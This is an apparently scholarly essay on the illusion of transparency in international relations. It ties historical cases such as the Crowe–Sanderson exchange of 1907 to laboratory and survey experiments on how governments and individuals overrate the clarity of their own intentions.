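Where Sanderson wrote that Britain had sometimes had to defend its interests in ways very inconvenient to German ambitions, Crowe commented in the margin: "But surely this is not an offence, but a duty." Sanderson had been describing an effect on Germany, and Crowe answered with a justification. Someone who sees his own conduct as a duty can easily miss that the people it affects have no reason to care whether it is one. In the notes that Corp prints, Crowe disputes Sanderson's history at several points but does not respond to the image of the giant.

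Sanderson and Crowe were closer on policy than the exchange suggests. Sanderson wanted Britain to consult Germany early and say frankly how far it could accept German views, because leaving the Germans out made them disproportionately angry. He thought it would be a misfortune if Germany came to believe that it would find "the British lion" in its path wherever it tried to expand. Crowe wrote beside this conclusion that he quite agreed and had said practically the same.

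Scholars have therefore described the exchange differently. Jervis treated Sanderson's reply as a rebuttal that persuaded few of his countrymen. Corp argues that Sanderson accepted Crowe's conclusions and questioned only historical detail, and that by then the office no longer had a real dispute over Germany. Both accounts can be true, because officials can agree on a policy but disagree about how it will look to others. But Corp understates the disagreement, because how a policy looks to the people it is aimed at is more than a historical detail, and Crowe's argument never considers the foreigner's view that Sanderson described.

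The reply had little effect, partly for reasons unrelated to psychology. Hardinge did not intend to show it to Lord Lansdowne, who had been foreign secretary when the agreement was signed, or to do anything more with it. Grey had already called Crowe's memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister and four other ministers. After reading the rest of the papers, he wrote that it "may all come to rest now". Corp shows that between 1902 and 1906 a small group, including Hardinge, used royal favour and a reorganisation of the office to promote men they approved of. By 1907 the senior officials nearly all reacted to Germany in the same way, so the office was poorly placed to notice how it looked from Berlin.

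The Foreign Office also relied on a false account of events in 1899, during the Boer War. Corp found that Hardinge gave this account to colleagues in 1906 and 1907, although despatches in the office's own files contradicted it. Nobody seems to have checked, so some of the officials' confidence that Germany was hostile rested on an untrue story, regardless of how transparent they believed their own intentions to be.

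Over the next few years the government kept seeking an agreement with Germany, but by Corp's account the Foreign Office had little enthusiasm for the effort and expected it to fail. Many historians have held that Germany's fleet left Britain no choice. Jervis wrote in 1988 that we still cannot be sure whether the answer that guided British policy was correct. The papers of 1907 show clearly that one able official took his country's innocence for granted, while Sanderson saw the problem. They are not evidence that Britain would have been safer if Sanderson's view had prevailed, since that depends on how Germany would have treated a more accommodating Britain.

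### Threats of war, 1938–1941

Germany and Britain tried to limit their bombing early in the Second World War, as described earlier from George Quester's study. This is in one way a purer case than the one in 1907, because the assurance consisted of actions. An air force that means to spare cities can show this only through what it hits, and the enemy on the ground counts the hits but not the targets left alone.

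Jervis says only that confusion about the limits helped undermine them. Both countries were already at war, and either might have dropped its restraint once it saw an advantage. The case is therefore weak evidence that clearer signals would have kept the limits in place.

Britain had also relied on other countries' perceptions of its strength before the war. In the late 1930s ministers argued about how to deter Hitler. Sir Thomas Inskip, who was responsible for co-ordinating defence, wanted to hold down military spending because he thought Britain's reputation for economic stability made other countries rate its power of resistance well above what its ships, aircraft and battalions would suggest. Churchill replied that a great British army was one of the surest bulwarks of peace. Jervis observes that both men were making claims about what would impress Hitler, and that neither tried as hard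 as he might have to find out. Inskip in particular assumed that Berlin could see the economic strength that the Treasury saw.

Hitler and many Japanese leaders expected that Britain and the United States would not fight for long. Jervis thinks the two countries could at least have tried to correct this expectation. Neville Chamberlain could have explained why he had given up appeasement and why Britain could not let any power dominate the continent. Franklin Roosevelt could have stressed that his country tended to swing between isolation and total involvement, and had no tradition of fighting limited wars. But British and American leaders would have had to admit that their past conduct could be read as a willingness to sacrifice friends and accept dishonourable settlements, and they found that reading too far-fetched to deserve an answer.

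Correcting the mistake might not have prevented either war. In Jervis's view, Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up China, and Hitler could not be stopped without fighting.

### Cases from the Cold War

American threats against North Vietnam in the 1960s failed even though the North Vietnamese understood them. American officials worked hard to convince North Vietnam that they would fight a long war and inflict very heavy damage. Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, argued that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, now had industry to protect and was "no longer a guerilla fighter with nothing to lose". Jervis concludes that the Americans concentrated on their credibility and overlooked the real difficulty: North Vietnam cared enough about reunifying the country to accept the war they were threatening. Making American intentions clearer would not have helped, though someone who knew only that the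 threat had failed could easily have blamed poor communication.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American navy harassed Soviet submarines without authority from Washington. Jervis suggests that this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. If so, the harassment had some of the effect of a deliberate warning, though no policymaker had chosen it. Jervis mentions the case as an exception to the idea that a message has to be understood as its sender meant it, and doubts that such luck is common.

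The crisis ended when Moscow agreed to remove its missiles and President Kennedy promised that the United States would not invade Cuba. The settlement combined a threat with the explicit assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs. The Soviet government accepted these terms, so it must have given the promise some weight. It is hard to say how much, because a government facing superior forces close to an enemy's coast might have withdrawn in return for a weaker promise.

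Writers on misperception often cite three Cold War episodes in which a government called its own conduct defensive and the other side reacted with alarm. In 1950, American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, and China entered the war. Moscow described the missiles it sent to Cuba as defensive. In 1983 there were signs that Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Historians disagree about whether Mao Zedong would have intervened in Korea in any case, and about how serious the alarm of 1983 was. American records can show what Washington thought others could see, but they cannot settle either dispute because they cannot establish what leaders in Beijing and Moscow believed and would have done.

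### What chosen cases cannot show

All these episodes are well known because something went wrong, or nearly did. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a historian studies 20 threats that ended in a crisis or a war and finds that in 15 of them, or 75%, the threatener had thought its harmless aims were obvious. The belief looks like a cause. But suppose that 80 other threats ended peacefully, and that in 60 of those the threatener had thought the same. The rate among the peaceful cases is also 75%, so the belief is common but unrelated to the outcome. If only 20 of the 80 had held the belief, it would be three times as frequent among the failures, which is an important finding. The historian would still overestimate how common the belief is, since the rate across all 100 threats would be 35%.

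There are no figures for how often states at peace misread each other. Jervis suspects that peaceful relationships owe more to routine and to limits on what each state can do than to accurate perception. If he is right, states that get along may misread each other about as often as states that fight, without ever finding out. Successful threats are also hard to recognise, because a war that was prevented leaves no records. Jervis made a related complaint about the spiral theorists of the 1960s, who he thought ignored many cases that contradicted their view that using power is self-defeating.

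Leaders sometimes write for effect, and some have no settled view until they have acted and need one. Before 1914 Grey and the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg both made famous gloomy predictions about a coming war, and it remains unclear whether these were their considered judgments. A confidential memorandum is better evidence than a speech, but Crowe was trying to win an argument inside his office, and he risked nothing there by claiming that England sought no quarrels.

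The target's statements raise the same difficulty. A government that complains of encirclement may be frightened, or it may have found that complaining brings concessions. Crowe compared Germany's behaviour since 1890 to a blackmailer's, whose demands grow each time the victim pays. On that view, reassuring Berlin would have been a mistake even if some of its fears were real. A threatener's surprise does not prove an honest error either, since a government whose threat has backfired has reason to say that no one could have foreseen it.

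Finally, a state may have misread its rival without the misreading causing the crisis. To find out whether a misreading caused a crisis, a historian has to ask what would have happened without it, and the records can't show that. Tyrrell thought the Germans had simply read too much into the agreement of 1904. If he was right, an accurate reading might have spared Europe the Moroccan crisis. But if Crowe was right that Germany depended on keeping its neighbours apart, an accurate reading would have alarmed Berlin just as much, because Britain and France really had made up their quarrel.

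## Laboratory experiments on how readable people think they are

Psychologists have asked liars, negotiators, speakers and writers of e-mail to predict how others would read them, then checked the predictions against what other people understood. Most found that people overrate how easily others read them. Nobody can measure how far Crowe overrated Britain's clarity in the Moroccan crisis, because no one asked him in 1904 to predict how Berlin would read the agreement with France.

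Progress Focused's *The illusion of transparency* (2020) describes an experiment in which people tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while others tried to name it. The listeners did badly, though the tappers had expected them to do much better. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, and it is hard to imagine the taps without it.

### Hidden feelings and bargaining goals

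*The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) gave the usual name to people's tendency to overestimate how easily others can read them. In one of its three sets of studies, people lied to others and then judged whether the others had noticed. About half the liars thought they had been caught, but only about a quarter had, according to You Are Not So Smart (2010), a popular psychology site. In the other two sets, people overestimated how plainly their faces showed disgust at a foul drink or alarm at a possible emergency.

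These people were mostly hiding something, whereas Jervis's twelfth hypothesis concerns governments that are not trying to hide their aims. A liar is more like a government that plans an attack and fears that its rival has guessed. Psychologists who later set out to study honest speakers noted that nobody had yet observed the illusion in people telling the truth. The lying studies are therefore only indirect evidence for Jervis. They show that people overestimate how much of what they think and feel others can see, but a peaceful government makes a slightly different mistake when it expects a rival to believe in its goodwill.

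Bargaining comes closer to the situation states face, because negotiators want to reveal some of their aims and hide others. Jacquie Vorauer and Stephanie-Danielle Claude found in 1998 that negotiators overestimated how easily others could identify their goals. In *The illusion of transparency in negotiations* (2003), Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec studied hiding and revealing separately. Negotiators who were trying to conceal their preferences overestimated how much they had revealed. In another study, experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences also overestimated how well their partners could discern them. This last finding is the most useful of the bargaining results for judging Jervis's claim, because these negotiators had practice and wanted the other side to understand.

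The stronger party may be less prone to the illusion of transparency. Progress Focused reports that Garcia found in 2002 that the illusion was greater in the weaker negotiator. If that held between states, a powerful state making a threat would overestimate its own clarity less than its target would. But the same page reports the illusion among managers giving feedback to employees, so having more power does not remove it.

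### Meanings people try to convey

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002) asked 40 speakers, each paired with a listener, to say ambiguous sentences aloud so that the listener would understand one particular meaning. Twelve of the sentences had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man might be holding the gun. Another four contained a word with two meanings, such as "letter". The speakers knew beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous but still thought their intonation would make the intended meaning clear.

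*Illusion of Transparency*, Eliezer Yudowsky's essay on why explanations fail, reports an experiment in which speakers expected listeners to understand them 72% of the time, but listeners did so only 61% of the time.

A second pair of figures from this experiment is easy to get backwards. Schonwald, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University of Chicago news report, wrote that when speakers thought they had got their meaning across, they were wrong 46% of the time, and that they made the opposite mistake in only 12% of cases. That can't be right if the other numbers are. Out of 100 sentences, speakers would have been wrong about 33 of the 72 they thought successful. Since listeners misunderstood 39 in all, only 6 failures would remain among the 28 sentences that speakers had given up on, so most of those would have succeeded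 after all. The numbers do fit if speakers believed they had succeeded with 46% of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and believed they had failed with 12% of those that listeners understood:

0.46 × 39 + 0.88 × 61 ≈ 72.

On this reading, speakers missed nearly half of their failures but only an eighth of their successes.

Written messages lack intonation. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone in e-mail. In one, senders expected recipients to tell sarcastic messages from serious ones about 78% of the time. Recipients did so about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers argued that senders "hear" the sarcasm as they type and have trouble noticing that the text doesn't convey it. Governments put many of their warnings in writing, often in language that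 several departments have toned down.

Listeners are overconfident too, which makes the speaker's mistake harder to discover. In Keysar and Henly's experiment, listeners who had misunderstood were as confident as those who had understood. Lau and colleagues (2022) found an even larger gap between perceived and actual understanding among Chinese speakers and listeners (reported in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding*). Listeners understood about 44% of the time, but speakers put the figure at 70% and the listeners themselves put it at 85%. When 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings and chose among English versions of the possible meanings, they also overestimated their understanding. A target that is sure it has understood a threat has no reason to ask what the threatener meant.

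### Why people overrate their clarity

Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec attributed the error to incomplete adjustment. To guess how obvious his lie is to someone else, a liar starts from his own experience, which includes a pounding heart and knowledge of the lie. He knows that the other person lacks these and lowers his estimate, but not by enough. Gilovich and Savitsky's review, *The Spotlight Effect and the Illusion of Transparency*, gives the same explanation for why people overestimate how much others notice their appearance and behaviour.

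Epley and colleagues (2004) found that people estimate what others perceive by starting from their own perceptions and adjusting away from them in steps. Time pressure made the estimates more self-centred, and rewards for accuracy made them less so.

A related idea, the curse of knowledge, would make the explanation simpler. People who know a fact find it hard to imagine not knowing it, even when the fact isn't about them. Keysar found support for this in an experiment that Yudowsky retells. Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". Of the readers who knew that the dinner had been bad, 59% took the message as sarcastic and thought June would too. Of those who knew that it had been good, only 3% expected her to hear sarcasm. June got the same message in both cases and didn't know how the dinner had gone. The readers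 were bystanders, so knowing how the dinner had gone was enough to mislead them.

But simply knowing the intended meaning did little to mislead people in Keysar and Henly's second experiment. They told people what each speaker had meant, played them recordings of the sentences, and asked what the listener had understood. According to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, 37 of these overhearers estimated a success rate of 56% on average, slightly below the true figure, whereas the speakers had estimated 72%. Van Boven and colleagues also ruled out the curse of knowledge as the full explanation for their negotiators' behavior. Together, these results suggest that knowing the intended meaning can mislead anyone, and that trying to convey it misleads the speaker further.

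Fay, Page and Serfaty (2010), in *Listeners influence speakers’ perceived communication effectiveness*, had speakers read ambiguous sentences either to a listener or alone, and then estimate how well they would be understood. Speakers overestimated only when a listener was there. If they were simply projecting their own knowledge, they should have overestimated when alone too. The researchers concluded that the presence of another person produces the overconfidence. That is hard to reconcile with the e-mail experiments, in which senders were also overconfident, although an e-mail does have a recipient.

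### Where the finding stands

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with lies and with disgust. In one replication, people read true and false memories aloud and overestimated how many listeners would identify them as the liar. When the experimenters made the task easier and let listeners express degrees of doubt, they could distinguish lies from truth to some extent. So the gap between how often speakers expect to be caught and how often they are can shrink because listeners detect lies better, even if speakers' expectations don't change.

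The work on speakers has been extended the most, and it shows that familiarity raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. Kenneth Savitsky and Keysar seated 24 married couples so that they could not see each other and had them exchange ambiguous everyday phrases with spouses and with strangers. Speakers were more confident that their spouses had understood them, without good reason, according to UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds*. A similar experiment with 60 students and their friends found the same pattern. Most recently, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* that Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a distant Chinese dialect.

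Most of this support comes from new tasks that show the same pattern, and many of the participants were students. The variety of tasks is good evidence that the effect is real but weaker evidence of its size, because the gap between predicted and actual understanding depends heavily on the task. It was 11 points for Keysar and Henly's speakers, 22 for the e-mail writers and 26 for the Chinese speakers. The experimenters chose messages that were easy to misread, so the gaps may well be smaller in ordinary conversation. Researchers also still disagree about the mechanism.

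### From people to governments

Yudkowsky repeats an example from the psychologists Keysar and Dale Barr. Two days before Germany invaded Poland, Neville Chamberlain wrote a letter meant to make clear that Britain would fight, but Hitler took its polite wording as conciliatory. If Jervis is right that Hitler expected Britain to fight and doubted only that it would keep fighting after Poland fell, a blunter letter might have changed little. Keysar and Barr had good evidence about conversation, but they relied on this one story to extend it to war.

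Professional training doesn't seem to prevent this error. In a 2010 study, Chang, Keysar and colleagues examined young doctors handing patients over to the next shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming doctor did not recognise the piece of information that the departing doctor considered most important, yet the departing doctors thought the handovers had gone well. The doctors were doing their own jobs, with a shared vocabulary and serious consequences if they failed. They were also on the same side, unlike officials facing a rival.

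In all these experiments one person sent the message and predicted how it would be understood, whereas governments usually decide in groups. Consulting a colleague who did not draft the threat might reduce the error, since Keysar and Henly's overhearers judged clarity better than the speakers did. But a group might increase the error if everyone in it already knows that the policy is defensive, because then nobody is in June's position and each person's confidence reassures the others. The British Foreign Office of 1907, where Sanderson had retired and the remaining senior officials mostly agreed about Germany, looks more like the second case. Both possibilities are conjecture drawn from experiments on individuals.

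Intelligence services could help by reporting how a rival has taken a threat, since the speakers in these experiments had no such report. An analyst who only tells ministers that a threat "could be misread" may accomplish little, because Keysar and Henly's speakers were warned that their sentences were ambiguous and still overestimated how well they were understood. Bringing ministers the rival's own description of the threat might work better. But secret sources also add to what a government knows and others don't, as with the officials who knew about the U-2 flights, and this could make it harder for the government to judge how clear it has been. The laboratory evidence allows only a guess about whether intelligence makes governments more or less realistic about this.

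Rivals also lie, whereas listeners in the sentence experiments had no reason to suspect the speaker. Suspicion surely makes it harder to convey an honest assurance. Negotiation experiments give this some support. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026), on bargaining over a fixed amount, proposes that people expect less honesty from their counterparts than they get. Jervis's claim, though, concerns whether the honest party allows for this suspicion. A state that has been lied to might readily imagine that others doubt its own assurances, or it might, like Crowe, suspect only the other side. In the experiments with spouses and friends, people were less overconfident with strangers than with those close to them. This gives some hope that governments, which seldom feel close to their rivals, will be less overconfident with them, but none of those experiments involved enemies.

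Time pressure and rewards for accuracy have both been tested on individuals, and they would have opposite effects in a crisis. Officials have more reason than students to get the answer right, but often only hours to do it. The Chicago lab also lists experiments in which people from Chinese backgrounds were more sensitive to a speaker's perspective than Americans were. These results don't show that Chinese officials are immune to overrating their clarity, since the speakers who overrated theirs by 26 points were Chinese.

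In the invented example used to discuss Jervis's argument, a threatener certain that its target knew it to be harmless saw the target arm, and raised its estimate that the target was aggressive from 30% to 77%. Keysar and Henly's speakers were overconfident but far from certain. A threatener that shared their confidence, and so saw a 72% chance that the target understood its aims, would raise its estimate to 56%. One that used the accurate figure of 61% would raise it to 51%. With the larger error of the Chinese speakers, who estimated 70% when the truth was 44%, the two estimates would be 55% and 44%. The error therefore adds 5 points in the first case and 11 in the second. These numbers shouldn't carry much weight, because the share of sentences that listeners understand is only a rough stand-in for the chance that a rival believes in one's goodwill. But an error of this size would rarely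 turn a cautious government into a frightened one after a single exchange. For Jervis's mechanism to do serious damage, governments would have to be much surer of their own clarity than people in laboratories are, or make the same mistake repeatedly as threats accumulate.

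## Survey experiments with American and Chinese respondents

The laboratory experiments on speakers and negotiators did not involve enemies, but survey experiments can ask respondents to imagine a dispute with one. Each respondent reads a randomly assigned version of the dispute, so a large enough difference between the groups' answers must come from the detail that varies.

An ideal experiment would ask Americans how they think Chinese people see an American move, ask Chinese people how they do see it, and compare the answers. Most studies are less direct and measure how threatening respondents find the rival, or whether people become less warlike when they try to see its point of view.

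### How common the pattern is

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran paired survey experiments in China and the United States. They looked for what they call security-dilemma thinking, in which people believe that their own country acts defensively and fail to realise how the other side perceives it. This is close to Jervis's twelfth hypothesis, applied to citizens instead of decision-makers. According to a summary in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, they found signs of it in both publics, and it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

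Researchers cannot assign nationality at random, so a difference between American and Chinese respondents is harder to explain than a difference between answers to randomly assigned versions of a question. American warships patrol near China's coast, while Chinese warships rarely come near California, and that alone could make the same kind of move look different to the two publics. They also follow different news, and some Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell a survey company. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that Chinese people reason differently about threats.

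Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and tested four ways that theorists have suggested states might escape the security dilemma. They prompted respondents to consider whether offensive and defensive forces can be told apart, how far the two economies depend on each other, the role of nuclear weapons, and the fact that the dilemma works in both directions. None of the prompts readily reduced the sense of threat, and Bell and Quek concluded that their findings fit the view that the dilemma is relatively intractable.

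The last prompt comes close to Butterfield's point that the other side is frightened too. If people had merely forgotten this, the reminder should have helped, but it didn't. Respondents may have disbelieved it, or believed it and still thought the rival dangerous, as a state facing threats can when it worries about the rival's next government. Because a short prompt is a weak treatment, its failure is poor evidence about what an arms treaty or decades of trade would do.

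*War or Peace?* (2017), an earlier study, had more success with trade. It used a two-person game, played for money, in which each player decides whether to strike the other first. The players in the first experiment were college students, 115 from the United States, 106 from China and 99 from Japan. Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and Americans more often than they struck their compatriots. In the second experiment, 127 American adults first watched real CNN interviews in which experts described economic ties between the United States and China either positively or negatively. Those who saw the positive version struck Chinese players less often, but not Japanese players. The negative version made viewers angrier about China's rise and more likely to strike.

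These results are compatible with Bell and Quek's. Striking an unknown Chinese player in a game is different from judging how dangerous the Chinese state is, and the sample was small, with 127 people split between two versions. The more useful finding for Jervis's argument is that players struck mainly in defense, because they feared being struck. A player who attributed such a strike to greed would have been wrong.

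### When taking the rival's perspective backfires

If states forget how they look to rivals, the obvious remedy is to have their leaders and citizens imagine it. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, by Casler and Groves, finds this idea in the foreign policy doctrines of the last two Democratic administrations in the United States. Casler and Groves tested it by asking Americans to take the perspective of the leader of India or China, then asking how much they supported treaty commitments to cut carbon emissions or give up tactical nuclear weapons. Landau-Wells (2024) reports in *Effort versus accuracy* that the exercise increased support for cooperation only among people with particular partisan leanings.

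Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that perspective taking changed the policies their respondents preferred, but could often lead to escalation. According to Landau-Wells's summary, the direction of the change depended on what people already believed about the adversary. People who habitually try to see things from others' point of view behaved much like people who had been told to do so.

Suppose an American believes that China wants to drive the United States out of Asia. When he is asked to consider a U.S. naval patrol from China's point of view, he imagines a government with that aim, which sees the patrol as an obstacle. The hostile plan he imagines becomes more vivid, and a tougher response seems more sensible to him. Another American, who believes that China mainly wants to protect its coast, does the same exercise and imagines a government that is alarmed. Both sincerely took China's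 perspective, but they started with different beliefs about what China wants.

Perspective taking can also backfire when people perceive threats to their identities and goals, according to the University of Hong Kong summary. People who look at their own country through a rival's eyes often see something unflattering. In 1907, Sanderson described the British Empire to Crowe in this way, and Crowe responded by defending Britain's conduct.

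The invented example used earlier can show how these effects offset each other. Seeing the target arm raised the threatener's estimate that the target was aggressive from 30% to 77% if the threatener overrated its own clarity, but only to 33% if it understood how its warning had looked. If imagining the target's point of view corrected this mistake but also made the threatener more suspicious of the target's aims, its starting estimate would have to rise from 30% to above 75% before it ended up more alarmed than the mistake would have left it. For the milder threatener, which was merely unsure what the target knew and ended at 46%, a rise from 30% to above 43% would be enough. Perspective taking therefore helps most when people are badly mistaken about their own clarity, and it can easily do net harm when they are only a little mistaken.

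*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint, reanalyses data from earlier surveys and experiments in China and the United States to study Chinese support for escalation in the South China Sea. Its result is more hopeful, since perspective taking reduced the preference for escalation. But little of the effect came from changes in how people perceived the security dilemma, so understanding the rival's fear was not the main reason people softened.

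The average can shift towards restraint even if the exercise hardens many people. If it moved 70% of respondents five points towards restraint and the other 30% five points towards escalation, the average would move two points towards restraint. The hopeful average and the warning from Kertzer and his co-authors can therefore both be right. A government would need to know which group its officials belonged to.

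In the same reanalysis, nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, and did so more strongly among people who attributed hostile motives to the other side. In simulations based on these results, even a moderate rise in nationalism made mutual escalation considerably more likely. However, the nationalism finding is a correlation, and the simulation results depend on the assumptions used. The first version, posted in September 2025, had not been peer reviewed.

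### Guessing what other people fear

Experiments like these change how hard people try to see another point of view, but they don't measure whether people understand it correctly. Landau-Wells measured this with 839 American respondents, after a pilot with 297. Her study covered climate change and illegal immigration, which divide Americans, so nobody had to interpret the views of a foreign government or an enemy.

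She assigned half the respondents to describe their own fears about one of these issues. They rated it on nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury to themselves or financial loss, and rated their feelings about it on a list of ten emotions. The other half answered the same questions as they thought "people who are concerned about" the issue would. She could then compare their guesses with the first group's answers.

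People worry for different reasons, so she didn't require a guess to match any particular person's answers. She treated each set of answers as a point in a many-dimensional space and drew a boundary around the points from respondents who were at least moderately concerned, leaving out extreme outliers. A guess inside the boundary counted as accurate. She also generated 500 samples of random answers to show how well someone would do by chance.

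On average, the guessers beat chance, but only because of those who themselves thought the issue was about as dangerous as the worried respondents did. People who did not think it even moderately dangerous landed inside the boundary less often than random answers did, though their misses were closer to it than random misses. This can happen when people guess carefully from a mistaken assumption, because they keep missing by a little while random answers sometimes land inside by luck. Landau-Wells concluded that these respondents were making an effort but had the wrong picture of the people they were trying to understand.

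Sharing a party or an ideology explained less than sharing the belief in danger. Respondents who thought about the worried people's emotions first were no more accurate about the threats than those who took the questions in the other order. Some scholars of diplomacy have suggested that feeling what a rival feels helps people understand its reasons, but the results did not support this.

Jervis's threatener is in the same position as the respondents who guessed badly, because a government that knows it means no harm cannot share its target's belief that it is dangerous. Landau-Wells concludes that effort alone is unlikely to help where two sides disagree about what counts as a danger, and she mentions the security dilemma as an example. Unlike her respondents, who had only a questionnaire, governments have months and specialist staff, but they also face rivals who hide things. The experiment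 cannot show which difference matters more. It does make it hard to blame every misreading on laziness or deception, since people misread their own fellow citizens without either.

### Power and the sense of threat

Experiments in Beijing and the United States suggest that power does not make countries feel safe or judge their rivals calmly. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10% chance that the neighbour would eventually use its weapons against them. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that an attack on the nuclear sites would have a 90% chance of success. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack would have a 10% chance of success.

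Respondents whose country was described as stronger saw the neighbour as more of a threat, with an estimated effect of 0.25 on a ten-point question, although the stated danger was the same. They were also slightly more willing to attack, with an effect of 0.26. Power had the largest effect on those who had already said that other countries often have aggressive intentions towards China.

A larger version in May 2024, with 1,434 American adults, added a group whose country was much weaker than the neighbour, with only a 5% chance of a successful attack. People leading the powerful country were more likely than this group to think that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, and were more confident in their judgement. Their support for an attack was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale.

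That last difference is the largest but the least informative, since it is reasonable to favour an attack more when it is likely to work. The belief about intentions is a better test, because a neighbour's aims do not become more hostile when one's own bombers improve. The proposed explanation is that power makes people rely on gut feeling and pay less attention to others. Part of the evidence for this is that the powerful respondents were more willing to take risky military action immediately, but the better odds could again explain that.

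The same pattern appears outside these imagined crises, though less clearly. Among 245 members of the Russian elite interviewed in Moscow in 2020, those who felt that Russia's power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threatening. In more than 142 million words of American government documents from the Cold War, terms for American strength were closer to terms for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility than terms for American weakness were. But officials who want money have reason to mention threats, and an official who fears a rival may support the build-up that makes his country feel strong. In earlier experiments, Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found instead that the stronger side perceived less military threat.

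If the newer finding holds, a powerful state that threatens a target and sees it arm may overestimate the target's hostility both because it thinks its own intentions are plain, as Jervis described, and because it is powerful. This is in tension with the bargaining experiment mentioned earlier, in which the weaker negotiator was more prone to the illusion of transparency. Stronger parties may have a better idea than weaker ones of how they look to others, yet still judge the other side more harshly.

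### Whether signals reassure

Since imagining the other side's fears is unreliable, a state might do better to try to calm them. Some rationalists argue that a benign state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that it is reckless. Offensive realists answer that states have to assume the worst about one another, so no such gesture can reassure them. Yoder and Haynes (2021), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested this question in laboratory experiments modelled on Andrew Kydd's theory of how states build trust.

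The signals worked in the direction the theory predicted, but players cooperated significantly less often than it predicted, and whether reassurance was feasible depended heavily on the initial level of trust. Yoder and Haynes took this as some support for the offensive realists. Reassurance can ease the dilemma, but something the model leaves out seems to hold people back.

A target's initial trust affects its conclusions even if it reasons perfectly. In the earlier example, a withdrawal of invasion forces lowered a target's estimate of the chance of aggression from 40% to 10%. The same withdrawal would lower an estimate of 80% only to 40%, and an estimate of 90% only to 60%. Players who adjust their estimates by less than this need even stronger gestures.

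Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, measured something nearer to Jervis's error. In three experiments, some participants could sink costs, meaning they could spend something they would not get back to show their determination. Those randomly assigned high resolve did this more often, as theory predicts, but the recipients did not back down as the signallers expected. The two sides saw the same act of deterrence differently, although the theory of costly signals had assumed they would see it the same way. Jervis was mostly concerned with states that think they look harmless, and these signallers were trying to look determined, but both make a similar mistake about their audience.

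Kertzer, Yarhi-Milo and Renshon (2018) tested two kinds of signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both affected how determined a state seemed to leaders and to the public. But leaders varied a great deal in how credible they found the signals, and a threatening state cannot choose which leaders it faces. The differences depended more on leaders' general outlook on foreign policy than on their political or military experience.

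Breaking an assurance can also hurt a leader at home. Quek (2017) found that the public holds it against a leader who promises not to fight and then goes to war. This gives leaders some reason to keep a public promise of restraint, but the promise will reassure a rival only if the rival knows about the backlash and believes the leader would mind it.

A threat may also make it harder to comply. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways for the government to make concessions in a territorial dispute without losing public support. Respondents approved more of a leader who gave a justification such as China's peaceful identity, or who accepted mediation by the United Nations, than of one who simply conceded. Backing down in the face of American military threats was the only justification that lowered approval below that baseline, especially among nationalists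 and hawks. If Chinese leaders worry about public opinion, a threat that an American official might see as a good reason for Beijing to stop also makes stopping look like surrender.

### Groups and officials

Governments decide through committees, and laboratory work on individuals left open whether groups would correct the error or make it worse. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Kertzer and three co-authors (2025) report a large group experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve. Groups began with significantly higher estimates of that resolve than individuals did, and they changed their minds less in response to new information. In small groups, first impressions may therefore matter more than any later signal, costly or not.

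A group that thinks an adversary very determined does not necessarily think it hostile, and might even become more cautious. But slow updating would make mistakes about either determination or hostility last longer. If a cabinet decided in its first meeting that a rival wanted to expand, a later withdrawal of the rival's troops or an adviser's report that the rival was frightened would have to change the minds of several people who had already heard one another agree.

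In three further group experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues (2022) tested biases that make people more hawkish, such as assuming that any harm was intended, or thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it. Groups showed these biases as readily as individuals did. Groups with one person in charge did not differ significantly from groups in which everyone had an equal say. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people, with a slightly higher risk of dissension. This counts against the hope that a second opinion will usually correct the first, which was raised by the experiments in which overhearers judged a speaker's clarity better than the speaker did.

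The participants in most of these studies were ordinary citizens. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. He concluded that scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many gaps in their attitudes come more from elites' characteristics, such as age or education, than from their knowledge of politics. That makes the surveys more relevant to governments than they look. But it does not show how officials would answer after reading a secret briefing, or whether answers about an imagined crisis predict behavior in a real one.

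### Cultural contrasts, and asking instead of imagining

In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College Press monograph, Abbe (2026) argues that Americans and Chinese misread each other in different ways. Americans tend to project their own point of view onto others. East Asians are more flexible in adopting someone else's, but Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China. Abbe adds that the American view may be moving towards the Chinese one. She also argues that competition, paradoxically, makes accurate perception more important while creating conditions that amplify bias.

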